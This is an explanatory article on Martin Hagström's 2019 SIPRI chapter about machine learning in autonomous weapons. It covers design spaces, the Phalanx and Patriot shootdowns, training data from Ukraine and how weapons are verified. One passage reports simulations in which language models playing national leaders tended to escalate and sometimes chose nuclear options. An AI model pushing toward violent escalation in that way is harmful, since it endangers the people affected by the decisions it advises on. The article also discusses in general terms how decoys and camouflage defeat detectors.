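# Martin Hagström's 2019 SIPRI chapter on military applications of machine learning

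## The chapter, its author and its picture of an autonomous system

"Military applications of machine learning and autonomous systems" is a seven-page chapter by the Swedish defence researcher Martin Hagström. It appeared in Vincent Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), an essay collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies conflict and arms control. Hagström explains how an autonomous system works, what machine learning is (a family of statistical methods that find structure in data) and where armed forces might use it. He concludes that although weapons have long used automation, a weapon has to be controllable and predictable for its user. He also writes that it is "not obvious" that machine learning will be useful in systems where a failure can kill.

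In 2019 Hagström was deputy research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), where he managed the weapons and protection programme and helped the Swedish Armed Forces plan their research in that area. He had been one of three peer reviewers of Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a SIPRI survey that he cites for his main example. He later ran FOI's programme for unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems and has a background in navigation and control, according to a conference profile, Navy Leaders' *Martin Hagstrom*. The chapter reflects that background, as he usually takes his examples from aircraft in flight and describes autonomy as a control engineer would.

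Most of the essays in the volume grew out of talks at a workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants from 14 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The workshop was the first in a two-year project, supported by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, on how machine learning and autonomy might affect nuclear risk. Workshops in Beijing and Colombo followed. Fourteen experts wrote for the first volume.

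"Strategic stability", the term in the volume's title, has many definitions. Boulanin uses one from the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, who defines it as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or any other means. Hagström's seven-page chapter does not discuss strategic stability or nuclear weapons. The closest it comes is a passing mention of Aegis, an American system that can shoot down ballistic missiles. The chapter belongs to Part I of the volume, which is meant to clear up misconceptions about AI before other contributors discuss warheads and early warning. Boulanin opens Part I with a primer, Dimitri Scheftelowitsch of TU Dortmund University then gives a civilian engineer's view, and Hagström gives a military engineer's.

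Hagström had already worked out most of the chapter's ideas, and he set out the core of them in two pieces from 2016. Because the chapter is terse, his meaning is often clearer in those earlier pieces.

### Automatic or autonomous

Hagström defines an autonomous system as one that performs a task without human interference. An automatic system does the same, and he sees no technical difference between the two. He calls the distinction mainly semantic and says people use "autonomous" when the automation, the task and the surroundings are all complex. In his contribution to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross's report on an expert meeting it held that March, he also wrote that well-known technology tends to be called "automatic" and new technology "autonomous".

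This point about wording has a political consequence, which Hagström described in a Swedish essay in June 2016. Campaigners had been asking since 2013 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A ban needs a definition, and he thought a technical one was probably impossible because nobody can distinguish the feared future weapons from the missiles that armed forces already own.

Not everyone accepts the premise. Another speaker at the ICRC meeting held that an automated weapon follows preset rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one could choose among several courses of action, so its individual actions might surprise people even if its overall operation did not. John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research draws a similar distinction in his own chapter of the 2019 volume. The distinction is useful as a description, but it seems to be one of degree, since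 an autopilot also selects among many rudder positions in response to winds that no programmer listed in advance. The Red Cross avoided the difficulty by defining an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, whatever its makers call it. This definition covers many weapons already in service, and some participants thought it too broad a basis for regulation.

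### The model and its design space

The chapter's only diagram shows a system acting within an environment. The system has four parts: sensors, a mathematical model, a "decision" calculator and actuators. An aircraft on autopilot illustrates how these parts work together.

The sensors measure physical quantities such as air pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. The model turns these into what a pilot wants to know, the aircraft's *state*: its speed, height, direction and, with the help of satellite signals, position. The model also describes the forces that the air, the engine and gravity exert on the aircraft, and so relates actions to reactions. For example, if the elevator (the rudder that controls height) goes up, the aircraft goes up. If a gust pushes the aircraft below its set height, the calculator uses these relations to work out a response, and the actuators move the rudders.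 The aircraft climbs, the sensors take new measurements and the cycle starts again. Hagström means the scheme to cover decision-support software as well, where the output would presumably be advice on a screen.

Hagström put the quotation marks around "decision" deliberately. In the 2016 essay he complained that people speak of machines that decide, reason and judge, when what looks like a decision is the result of a calculation on a quantified description of the world. He would have liked the whole debate on autonomous weapons to drop such words. Following him at least partway is useful in practice, because if the calculator works only on what the model supplies, anyone worried about a machine's judgement should look first at the model and at what its designers left out of it.

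Hagström calls the system's modelled universe its *design space*. He uses the term for both the model and the range of situations it describes. The second meaning is the one that matters for safety. He writes that the system's behaviour is unpredictable outside this range because the system has no description of the world there.

Engineers build systems to cope with the unexpected, but Hagström said at the ICRC meeting that they use the word "unpredictable" in a narrow sense. They don't know in advance precisely how a road will turn or how the wind will vary, but they know that both will happen, and the model covers such variation in general terms. A truly unforeseen event is one that the model does not cover at all. When one occurs, the sensors may still deliver numbers and the calculator may still produce outputs, but the numbers no longer mean what the designers took them to mean. Nobody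 can say beforehand whether the system will respond well or badly.

*Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2020), Christer Ahlström's report on lethal autonomous weapons for a delegation of the Swedish foreign ministry, illustrates the idea with a car's cruise control. Hagström and Boulanin were both in the working group, but Ahlström alone is responsible for the text. A modern cruise control measures the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and its model relates both measurements to the brake and the throttle. If the model contains nothing else, it can't account for a bend that is too tight for the chosen speed, so the driver has to know not to use cruise control on such a road.

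This picture is slightly simplified. Behaviour inside the design space is predictable only as far as the model is accurate, and a model can be wrong even about situations its designers foresaw. Engineers have good ways to find such errors in the equations of flight, but a model that machine learning has derived from data is harder to inspect.

### The Phalanx gun

Hagström writes that self-guiding weapons have existed for 70 years or for more than a century, depending on the definition. Engineers developed the first autonomous aircraft during the First World War, and guided rockets and cruise missiles during the Second. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

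His main example is one of these, the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past every other defence. It dates from 1980 and fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about twenty seconds of firing. The gun can search for, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed, all without an operator.

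In Hagström's scheme, the radar is the sensor and the gun is the actuator, with a small model between them. The computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the point the gun defends, and how fast it is moving. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe these checks as three questions the control system "asks itself", the kind of phrase Hagström objects to. The gun engages only objects heading for the defended point at a speed between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust.

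None of this establishes whose aircraft it is. Some air defences interrogate an approaching object to check whether it is friendly, but Boulanin and Verbruggen note that such equipment is uncommon on close-in guns. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts how a Japanese warship's Phalanx shot down a friendly aircraft, an American A-6E attack plane, on 4 June 1996. Both crew members survived.

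Crews let the gun run by itself anyway, because incoming missiles at close range are too fast for manual control. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* relays a CNN report that the destroyer USS Gravely had to use its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea in early 2024.

So humans have to exercise control before they switch on the automatic mode. Hagström writes that the crew must first work through elaborate procedures to make sure the surroundings contain nothing the system could mistake for an enemy. In his terms, they check that the ship's surroundings match the design space.

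Humans also have some control over such weapons during use. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe crews who keep updating air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and an operator who can abort an attack. They also show that the power to abort may do little to prevent mistakes. In July 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed that Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and already convinced that they faced an attack, mistook the airliner for a descending combat aircraft and shot it down. The case supports Hagström's emphasis on preparation but does not prove that preparation is enough.

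The Phalanx is also a favourable example for Hagström because it protects one place, in surroundings that a crew can watch and clear. The same checks would be much less useful for the Israeli Harpy, which Ahlström says can fly over an area for hours in search of enemy radar stations. The conditions that the crew verified at launch may have changed by the time the weapon finds a target. Hagström concedes that the automated weapons in service typically have a specific purpose and a limited design space, and he sees many challenges in anything more wide-ranging.

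### The commander's responsibility

Hagström argued in the 2016 essay that if control comes before use, responsibility falls on whoever orders the use. Hundreds or thousands of people write the code of a fully automated weapon over a long period, so after an accident nobody can single out one of them as the weapon's designer. People must therefore agree beforehand how the system should behave and in which situations a commander may use it. Within those limits, the commander assesses the risks and is responsible for the effects. Hagström adds that as systems grow more complex, users need to understand more to foresee the consequences of using them.

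That is a demanding standard for commanders, and Hagström does not think it can be met completely. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports that at a SIPRI event in Geneva in April 2018, six weeks before the Stockholm workshop, he called perfect predictability impossible for autonomous weapons and stressed extensive testing and competent operators. So when he insists in the chapter that a weapon's behaviour must be predictable, he must mean predictable enough, though he does not say how predictable that is.

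Hagström's more recent statements mainly emphasize the environment. In *On the challenges of research* (2025), a set of slides for a naval technology conference, he remarks that automation is generic for the engineer but very specific to its context in use. As a pure control problem, a train is trivial because it moves in one dimension, a car is somewhat harder, and an aircraft is the hardest. In practice, rail has been very difficult to automate safely, and aircraft the least difficult. His other example is a small underwater vehicle, for which a fishing net is hard to detect and fatal. The physics of steering underwater doesn't cover fishing nets, so somebody who knows the coast has to add them to the model.

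## How machine learning builds a model from data, and where the chapter expects military use

Every autonomous system needs a model of its universe. Engineers can write the model explicitly from known equations or derive it from data with machine learning, which Hagström defines as "statistical methods of identifying structures in data". He says explicit modelling has worked better when engineers understand the design space well and can describe it mathematically, as they can with the aerodynamic forces on an aircraft. In his view, machine learning suits problems that lack a concise model but have a large set of data that implicitly describes the system's universe.

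### An equation and a photograph

Hagström gives no figures, but a calculation of the kind he has in mind shows the contrast. The lift on a wing equals ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient, where the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. With a density of 1.2 kg/m³, a speed of 50 m/s, an area of 10 m² and a coefficient of 0.5, the lift is 7,500 newtons, enough to hold up about 765 kilograms. At 100 m/s, with the other values unchanged, the lift is 30,000 newtons. An engineer can calculate this before anyone has flown the wing at that speed, and also knows roughly where the calculation stops being valid, for instance when the wing stalls.

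The equation still depends on some data, because the lift coefficient has to be measured. Scheftelowitsch, whose chapter precedes Hagström's in Boulanin's volume, warns that such estimated parameters can be imprecise or change over time. But the equation has only a few parameters, and each has a physical meaning.

A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and no known equation can determine from them whether the picture shows a tank. No single pixel is enough to identify one, because the same shade of grey may belong to a turret in one picture and a barn in another. If the tank moves slightly to the left, thousands of values may change while the right answer stays the same. A small patch can also matter more than all the rest of the picture. Scheftelowitsch gives the example of a German driving test picture of a ball on a residential road, from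 which the driver should infer that a child may follow.

### From examples to a model

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues built a model of this kind at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They wanted it to draw a box around a military vehicle in a photograph and identify which of 15 types it was. They used 959 photographs from the web: 360 for training, 150 for validation and 449 for testing.

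Such a detector is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs a photograph through the formula and calculates an error by comparing the output with the correct answer. It then works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and the error grows by 2 per unit increase in that weight, a step size of 0.01 gives a new weight of 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The goal is to find the weights *w* that minimise the average of error(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) over all the examples, where *x* is a photograph, *f*(*x*, *w*) the model's output and *y* the correct answer. Fokkinga and colleagues went through their training images 80 times.

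With so many weights, a model can fit the peculiarities of its training photographs, such as a background that happens to appear behind every howitzer. Researchers therefore compare versions of the model on the validation photographs, which they don't use to adjust the weights, and choose the version that works best. They then score that version on the test photographs. A high score is evidence that the model works on pictures like those in the test, but researchers can infer little from it about how the model performs on other pictures or which features it relies on.

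### The four uses

Hagström's main example of a suitable application is target recognition, which he calls broadly an image-recognition problem. The model takes an image from a camera or infrared sensor and outputs the location and type of any target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) that a system trained on battlefield footage detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, day and night. The system runs inside DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management software. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the range of target recognition on drones has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat.

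This clearly supports Hagström. Besides the 70% figure, a user needs to know the rate of false alarms, because a detector could find most of the tanks and also mark many barns as tanks. The ministry doesn't give that rate. Models trained on the same footage also steer drones through the last stage of an attack after an operator has picked the target, so they are already used in the weapons Hagström was doubtful about.

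In **anomaly detection**, software derives a pattern of normality from measurements of ordinary operation and raises an alarm when new measurements depart from it. The nearest recent case is a British project that, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor to protect a defence site from intruders. In general, such cables can serve as sensors because footsteps and digging disturb the glass and alter the light scattered back along it.

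The case supports Hagström only weakly, because in August 2026 the system was about to begin its first trial, and the government does not say whether the software looks for unusual activity or for the known signature of a footstep. Anomaly detection appeals to armed forces because it needs plenty of data from quiet nights but hardly any examples of attacks. Its weakness is that most unusual events are harmless. If a cable registers 10,000 harmless disturbances a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the guards get ten false alarms a day.

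Hagström argues that machine learning is useful in reconnaissance and surveillance because of the volume of data involved. A drone can stay in the air for a long time and send continuous video to an analysis centre, where people have to pick out what matters. Machine learning can reduce that video to a much shorter list of things worth an analyst's attention. The Ukrainian detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. According to United24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies*, the ministry also lists automated intelligence analysis among dozens of AI systems in use at the front.

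Hagström was right about this too, and it may be the use that best suits the methods. Data are plentiful, and missing a vehicle does little harm if nobody would otherwise have watched the video. It does more harm once analysts stop watching streams they used to watch.

**Decision support**, which uses reports and sensor data to propose courses of action, is the hardest of the four to judge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an American programme meant to link the services' sensors and commanders. AI is central to the part of the programme that organises and analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. Contractors have also built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes sequences of steps for attacking a target.

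So armed forces are investing in this use, as Hagström expected, but there is less evidence that it helps. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending a framework to measure the progress of the version of the programme that includes allies. Fujimoto and Benz also summarise experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Researchers got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models, though not with the models of late 2026.

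Hagström's test suggests why decision support is difficult. Armies have plenty of reports, but these can show only the outcome of the option a commander chose, not the outcomes of the options rejected. A decision to withdraw therefore usually has no correct label, unlike a photograph of a tank.

### When the data run out

Hagström describes three ways to get data. Engineers can use existing records, such as a database with many images of the same object or a large set of texts in several translations. They can collect measurements in real surroundings, for example by driving a car manually while its sensors record the road. Or they can simulate data.

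Hagström writes that there are no recordings of a new weapon and that real-life measurements are difficult. He does not explain why, but nobody can record a missile that does not exist yet, test firings are expensive, and an enemy's newest vehicles are not available for tests. That leaves simulation, and simulated data cannot go beyond the model that produces it.

Suppose a team trains a tank detector on images from a simulator that contains fields, forests, roads and five types of tank, but no snow or decoys. The team can render ten million images from every angle and at every hour of the day, but none will show snow. The detector will still label every picture taken in a snowy January, but nothing in its training supports those labels. In the simulator, everything shaped like a tank was a tank, so training never rewarded the detector for telling steel from rubber, and it may label an inflatable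 decoy a tank with a high score. Rendering more images from the same simulator would not fix either problem.

Simulation brings back the explicit modelling that machine learning was supposed to make unnecessary, because somebody has to program details such as snow into the simulator. It can still be useful, because programmers who cannot write down how to recognise a tank can draw one from a description of its shape, then use the simulated images to train a model to recognise tanks. However, the images will not include anything the programmers did not think of.

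Hagström concludes that machine learning might not be a solution for "inherently data-thin" problems, where experiments are impractical or impossible. He makes an exception for applications that are "not sensitive to this limitation" but gives no example. Go, which he mentions at the start of the chapter, would be one, since a program that contains the rules of the game has a complete description of the environment it operates in. Another might be a task in which errors do little harm.

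### Simulated and generated images

The TNO team's experiment tests his argument quite directly. Besides the few real photographs, Fokkinga and colleagues had 2,250 images rendered from 3D models of the vehicles. They also had images from a generative model, a program that produces pictures from text descriptions, which they had adapted using those few photographs. They tested every detector on the same set of 449 real photographs. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a detector finds and correctly names more vehicles and makes fewer false detections.

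| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulated | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The detector trained on the simulated images alone scored 26.6. Training on 120 real photographs, eight for each of the 15 types, therefore worked far better than training on 2,250 simulated images, as Hagström would have predicted. But adding simulated images to those 120 photographs raised the score by almost 15 points, and he did not discuss such mixtures. The scores probably overstate how well all the detectors work, because the photographs mostly show vehicles close up.

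Civilian researchers have found the same pattern. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), traffic detectors trained only on data from a driving simulator did poorly on real roads, and even small amounts of real data improved them markedly.

Nobody is sure why so little real data helps so much. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and Hagström's agency, FOI, suggests that simulated images contain artefacts that happen to distinguish one class from another. A detector can learn to rely on these artefacts, and a few real photographs may be enough to correct it.

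The same review covers the main attempt to get around the simulator's limit. Engineers vary the lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that the real world should fall somewhere inside the range. Several studies found that this variety helps more than realism. But Hofmeijer and colleagues also write, much as Hagström did in 2019, that some real-world variation may be impossible to predict, and therefore to model, so the gap between simulation and reality may never close completely.

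Camouflage missing from training data is a real example of the same problem as the missing snow. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on vehicles without camouflage and found that it did substantially worse on real photographs of camouflaged ones. They then used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 for vehicles under nets. Multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, was harder, with a gain of 4.4 points after the team adapted an editing model using 14 pairs of example images.

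One reading of this result is that an image editor is a simulator whose model comes from an enormous collection of pictures. It covers much more than a hand-built simulator does, and it can draw branches and nets because the collection is full of them. Multi-spectral camouflage is rare in general picture collections, so Hagström's limit still applies there. The researchers also knew they were preparing for camouflage, whereas a defender may not know which trick an opponent will use next.

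### Large pretrained models

Eight photographs per type would be far too few to train a detector from scratch. The TNO detector started from weights that other developers had trained on large collections of everyday images, so the military photographs only had to adapt it. This is the biggest change since Hagström wrote that machine learning requires large amounts of data. A project can now rely on others' data for most of the training and supply a few hundred examples of its own.

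Pretraining on everyday data helps less where military conditions differ from everyday ones. The detector that scored 26.6 on simulated images had the same pretraining, so pretraining did not make simulation sufficient. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model, without adapting it to military images, to classify vehicles in 289 images from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, so its average accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it would do on a new video. They link the spread to the quality of the videos and note that snow, smoke and camouflage can also degrade such models. Developers train these models on data with few military images, but that data may have included these public videos, which would inflate the scores.

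According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, models that connect images with language learn mainly from ordinary colour pictures, and what they learn may transfer poorly to thermal images, which armed forces use a great deal.

### Data from the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has supplied measurements from real combat, which Hagström said were hard to get. The Ukrainian ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and companies can train their models on them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain gained access in August 2026, and that Ukraine had announced a similar arrangement with Germany in April. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that a separate dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users took in more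 than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

Training data is no longer scarce for a drone that targets Russian vehicles. Whether data is scarce depends partly on whether there is a war, which Hagström does not consider.

Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so 5 million frames amount to far fewer than 5 million independent examples. Somebody also has to label them, and a developer told Euromaidan Press, for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that properly labelled and cleaned data are scarcer than raw data. The footage can also underrepresent some conditions. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a benchmark built from Telegram, X and YouTube videos, only 14% of which showed winter. Foreign firms may find such gaps hard to spot in the Ukrainian collection because, as Mukhina (2026) explains in *Ukraine is opening access to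 5 million frames of real combat*, the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system.

Even a complete record of the war would become outdated. CSIS notes that recognition models need continuous updates from the field because adversaries keep refining their ways of evading them. A record of one war is also only partly useful for another. The Australian Army Research Centre says this of the lessons of Ukraine in general, citing geography and politics, and it seems especially true of pictures. The ministry's list of targets includes no ships, so engineers designing an anti-ship missile for the Pacific would still face much the same shortage that Hagström described.

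## Why weapons built with machine learning are hard to predict and test

Even with plenty of data, someone has to show that a learned model is safe to put in a weapon. Hagström begins his explanation of why this is difficult with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions. To do either, a commander has to foresee what a weapon will do after launch, so developers test weapons extensively and change their methods slowly. Machine-learned models are statistical, complex and opaque, which makes them hard to *verify*, meaning to show by analysis and testing that a system meets its requirements before anyone uses it. Many weapon research programmes used machine learning in 2019, but according to Hagström the methods were not yet common in fielded systems.

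Hagström cites Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. This doesn't require certainty, so a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a commander to take reasonable care with it.

Hagström writes that one reason machine learning was uncommon in weapons is "likely" the difficulty of verifying a *black box*, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings are hard to understand. His source for the black-box problem is a 2018 blog post by Sentient, an AI company. Slow procurement probably mattered too. Engineers designed many of the weapons in service in 2019 before machine learning became good at recognising images, so those weapons would have lacked it even if verification had been easy.

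### What trials can show

The equation for lift allows engineers to test a wing at a few speeds and calculate its lift at others. If their measurements match the equation at 50 and 100 metres per second, they have good reason to trust it at 75. Nobody has an equation like that for a learned tank detector, so its success on two pictures is weak evidence that it will succeed on a third, even if the third looks to a person like something halfway between them. Verification therefore has to rely less on analysis and more on trials.

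Showing that a weapon has a lower failure rate takes many more trials, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a team tests a weapon 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A single failure in the first 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

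Both figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the 300 trials all took place in summer, a fifth of real use is in snow, and the weapon fails 30% of the time in snow. Its failure rate in real use would then be at least 6%. This problem occurred with the videos from Ukraine that Alblas and colleagues used, where a good score on one video did not predict the score on another.

A careful team also has to repeat its trials whenever it retrains a model, because retraining changes the weights and the new version may fail on pictures that the old one handled correctly. If a detector needs new training every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage, the team can't run 3,000 live trials each time. It will have to rely largely on simulation, which leaves out the same conditions in testing as in training.

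Computer scientists can also prove some things about a learned model without trials. For example, a toy detector might measure the brightness of two patches of a picture, *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and report a tank whenever 2*a* − *b* is above zero. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If each brightness can shift by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the detector will still report the tank. If each can shift by 0.3, the score can fall to 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the detector can miss the tank.

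For a real detector, a computer has to carry such ranges through millions of weights, and the ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything useful. The proof also covers only small changes to a particular picture. Nobody can express everything a camouflage net might do to the image of a tank as a range of brightness values. Hagström's claim that learned models complicate verification therefore seems right, though it doesn't mean that verification is impossible.

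### The Patriot shootdowns

Hagström adds that a highly automated system's behaviour can be so hard to understand that control fails even with humans in charge. He refers to fatal accidents, citing John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, a system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles.

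Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The contractor had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in a lower, more cluttered part of the sky, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles are too fast for manual engagement, and after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned against this reliance in a paper he wrote in 1992.

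During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then wanted another check before any further firing, so they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

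Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what that meant. The standby arrangement probably made the mistake easier, because under this safety measure an order to get ready had the effect of an order to shoot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

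A general asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is pessimistic. He writes that humans are very poor at supervising automation, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the policy on human control. The Army changed its training and increased oversight of decisions to fire, but he thinks the training was still too short. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

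Patriot is an odd example for an argument about machine learning, because its rules date from the 1970s and were almost certainly written by hand. The case shows that people can misunderstand any kind of automation. It may still support Hagström's argument, since a crew that misunderstands fixed rules is unlikely to do better with a model whose workings nobody can interpret.

### Understanding a weapon and predicting it

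Hagström asks that a weapon be predictable and that people understand its behaviour, and he usually mentions the two together, as if they were one requirement. The F-18 case suggests that they are different. Engineers could presumably have read every rule in Patriot's automatic mode, and the system followed those rules, but it still surprised the officer in charge. Conversely, a learned detector might be right in 2,999 of 3,000 realistic trials, so a commander could predict it very well within its design space even if nobody knew how it worked. Commanders already depend on soldiers whose brains they can't inspect. If predictability is what matters, armed forces could require good test results and stop worrying about opacity.

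Hagström doesn't consider this objection, but he has a good reply available. Test results show how often a weapon fails, but an officer planning an attack next to a village also has to judge whether it is likely to fail there, and an average over 3,000 trials is little help. If engineers know that a detector relies heavily on the shape of the gun barrel, they can warn the officer about a yard full of pipes. Understanding how a weapon works also helps after an accident. Investigators were able to trace the loss of the F-18 to interference, a mode and an order, and the Army could change its procedures. After a similar accident with a learned model, they might find out only that the model gave the wrong object a high score.

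The reply is convincing, but it does not require anyone to understand every weight in the model. A commander would do nearly as well with a reliable account of the light, weather, range and camouflage in which the detector works, and a warning when conditions change. Testers can produce much of this without knowing how the model works internally. They will miss conditions nobody thought to test, and a better understanding of the model might reveal some of those.

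### Predictable to the user, unpredictable to the opponent

Hagström writes that the commanding officer must be able to predict a weapon's effects, but the opponent must not be able to predict its behaviour. Scheftelowitsch likewise sees "at least a partial conflict of goals" between safety and predictability on one side and the need to defeat adversaries on the other. He thinks policymakers have to settle this conflict through doctrine and clearly defined uses.

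A weapon's effects can be predictable even when its movements are not, which resolves part of the conflict. For example, a missile can weave at random on its way to a ship. Nobody, including the commander, knows which way it will turn next, so it is harder to shoot down. But the commander still knows which ship it will attack, the area it will stay within and when its flight will end.

Random movement doesn't protect the sensors, however. An opponent who puts an inflatable tank in a field doesn't need to know the missile's route, only what the detector takes for a tank. Designers could make the detector unpredictable too, for example by switching at random between several models with different weaknesses, but this would also make the commander less sure what the weapon will attack.

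Secrecy partly solves this problem. A weapon that behaves exactly the same way every time can be predictable to a user who has run thousands of trials, yet unpredictable to an opponent who has never examined one. This advantage shrinks once the opponent captures a working example and tests it.

An opponent also makes test statistics unreliable. Suppose one pattern of netting always fools a detector and appears in one of every 1,000 test pictures. Testers would measure a failure rate of about 0.1% from this pattern and might be satisfied. An opponent who discovers it can put it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate to nearly 100%. Hagström makes the related point that proving a complex system predictable and proving it free of exploitable weaknesses are difficult for the same reason. Both require knowing how the system responds to inputs nobody has tried.

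### Current rules on testing

American policy was already consistent with Hagström's account of cautious development when his chapter appeared. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its 2023 replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps this requirement and adds provisions on AI.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. Limiting its effects in this way eases the double demand. Like Hagström, the Pentagon wants understanding as well as good results, so the directive also requires the technology to be transparent to the relevant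 personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it.

The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, but it sets no maximum failure rate and leaves officials to establish minimum thresholds. It lists new methods of testing and verification among the research priorities, which suggests that the Pentagon did not consider the existing ones adequate. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the algorithms quickly with new data, and that testers make sure after any change that critical safety features have not got worse. These two requirements are difficult to combine because faster updates leave less time for trials.

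The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Lawfare points out that the directive does not ban any type of weapon. It exempts several kinds from the senior review, including supervised defences such as Phalanx, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the directive is in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the review process.

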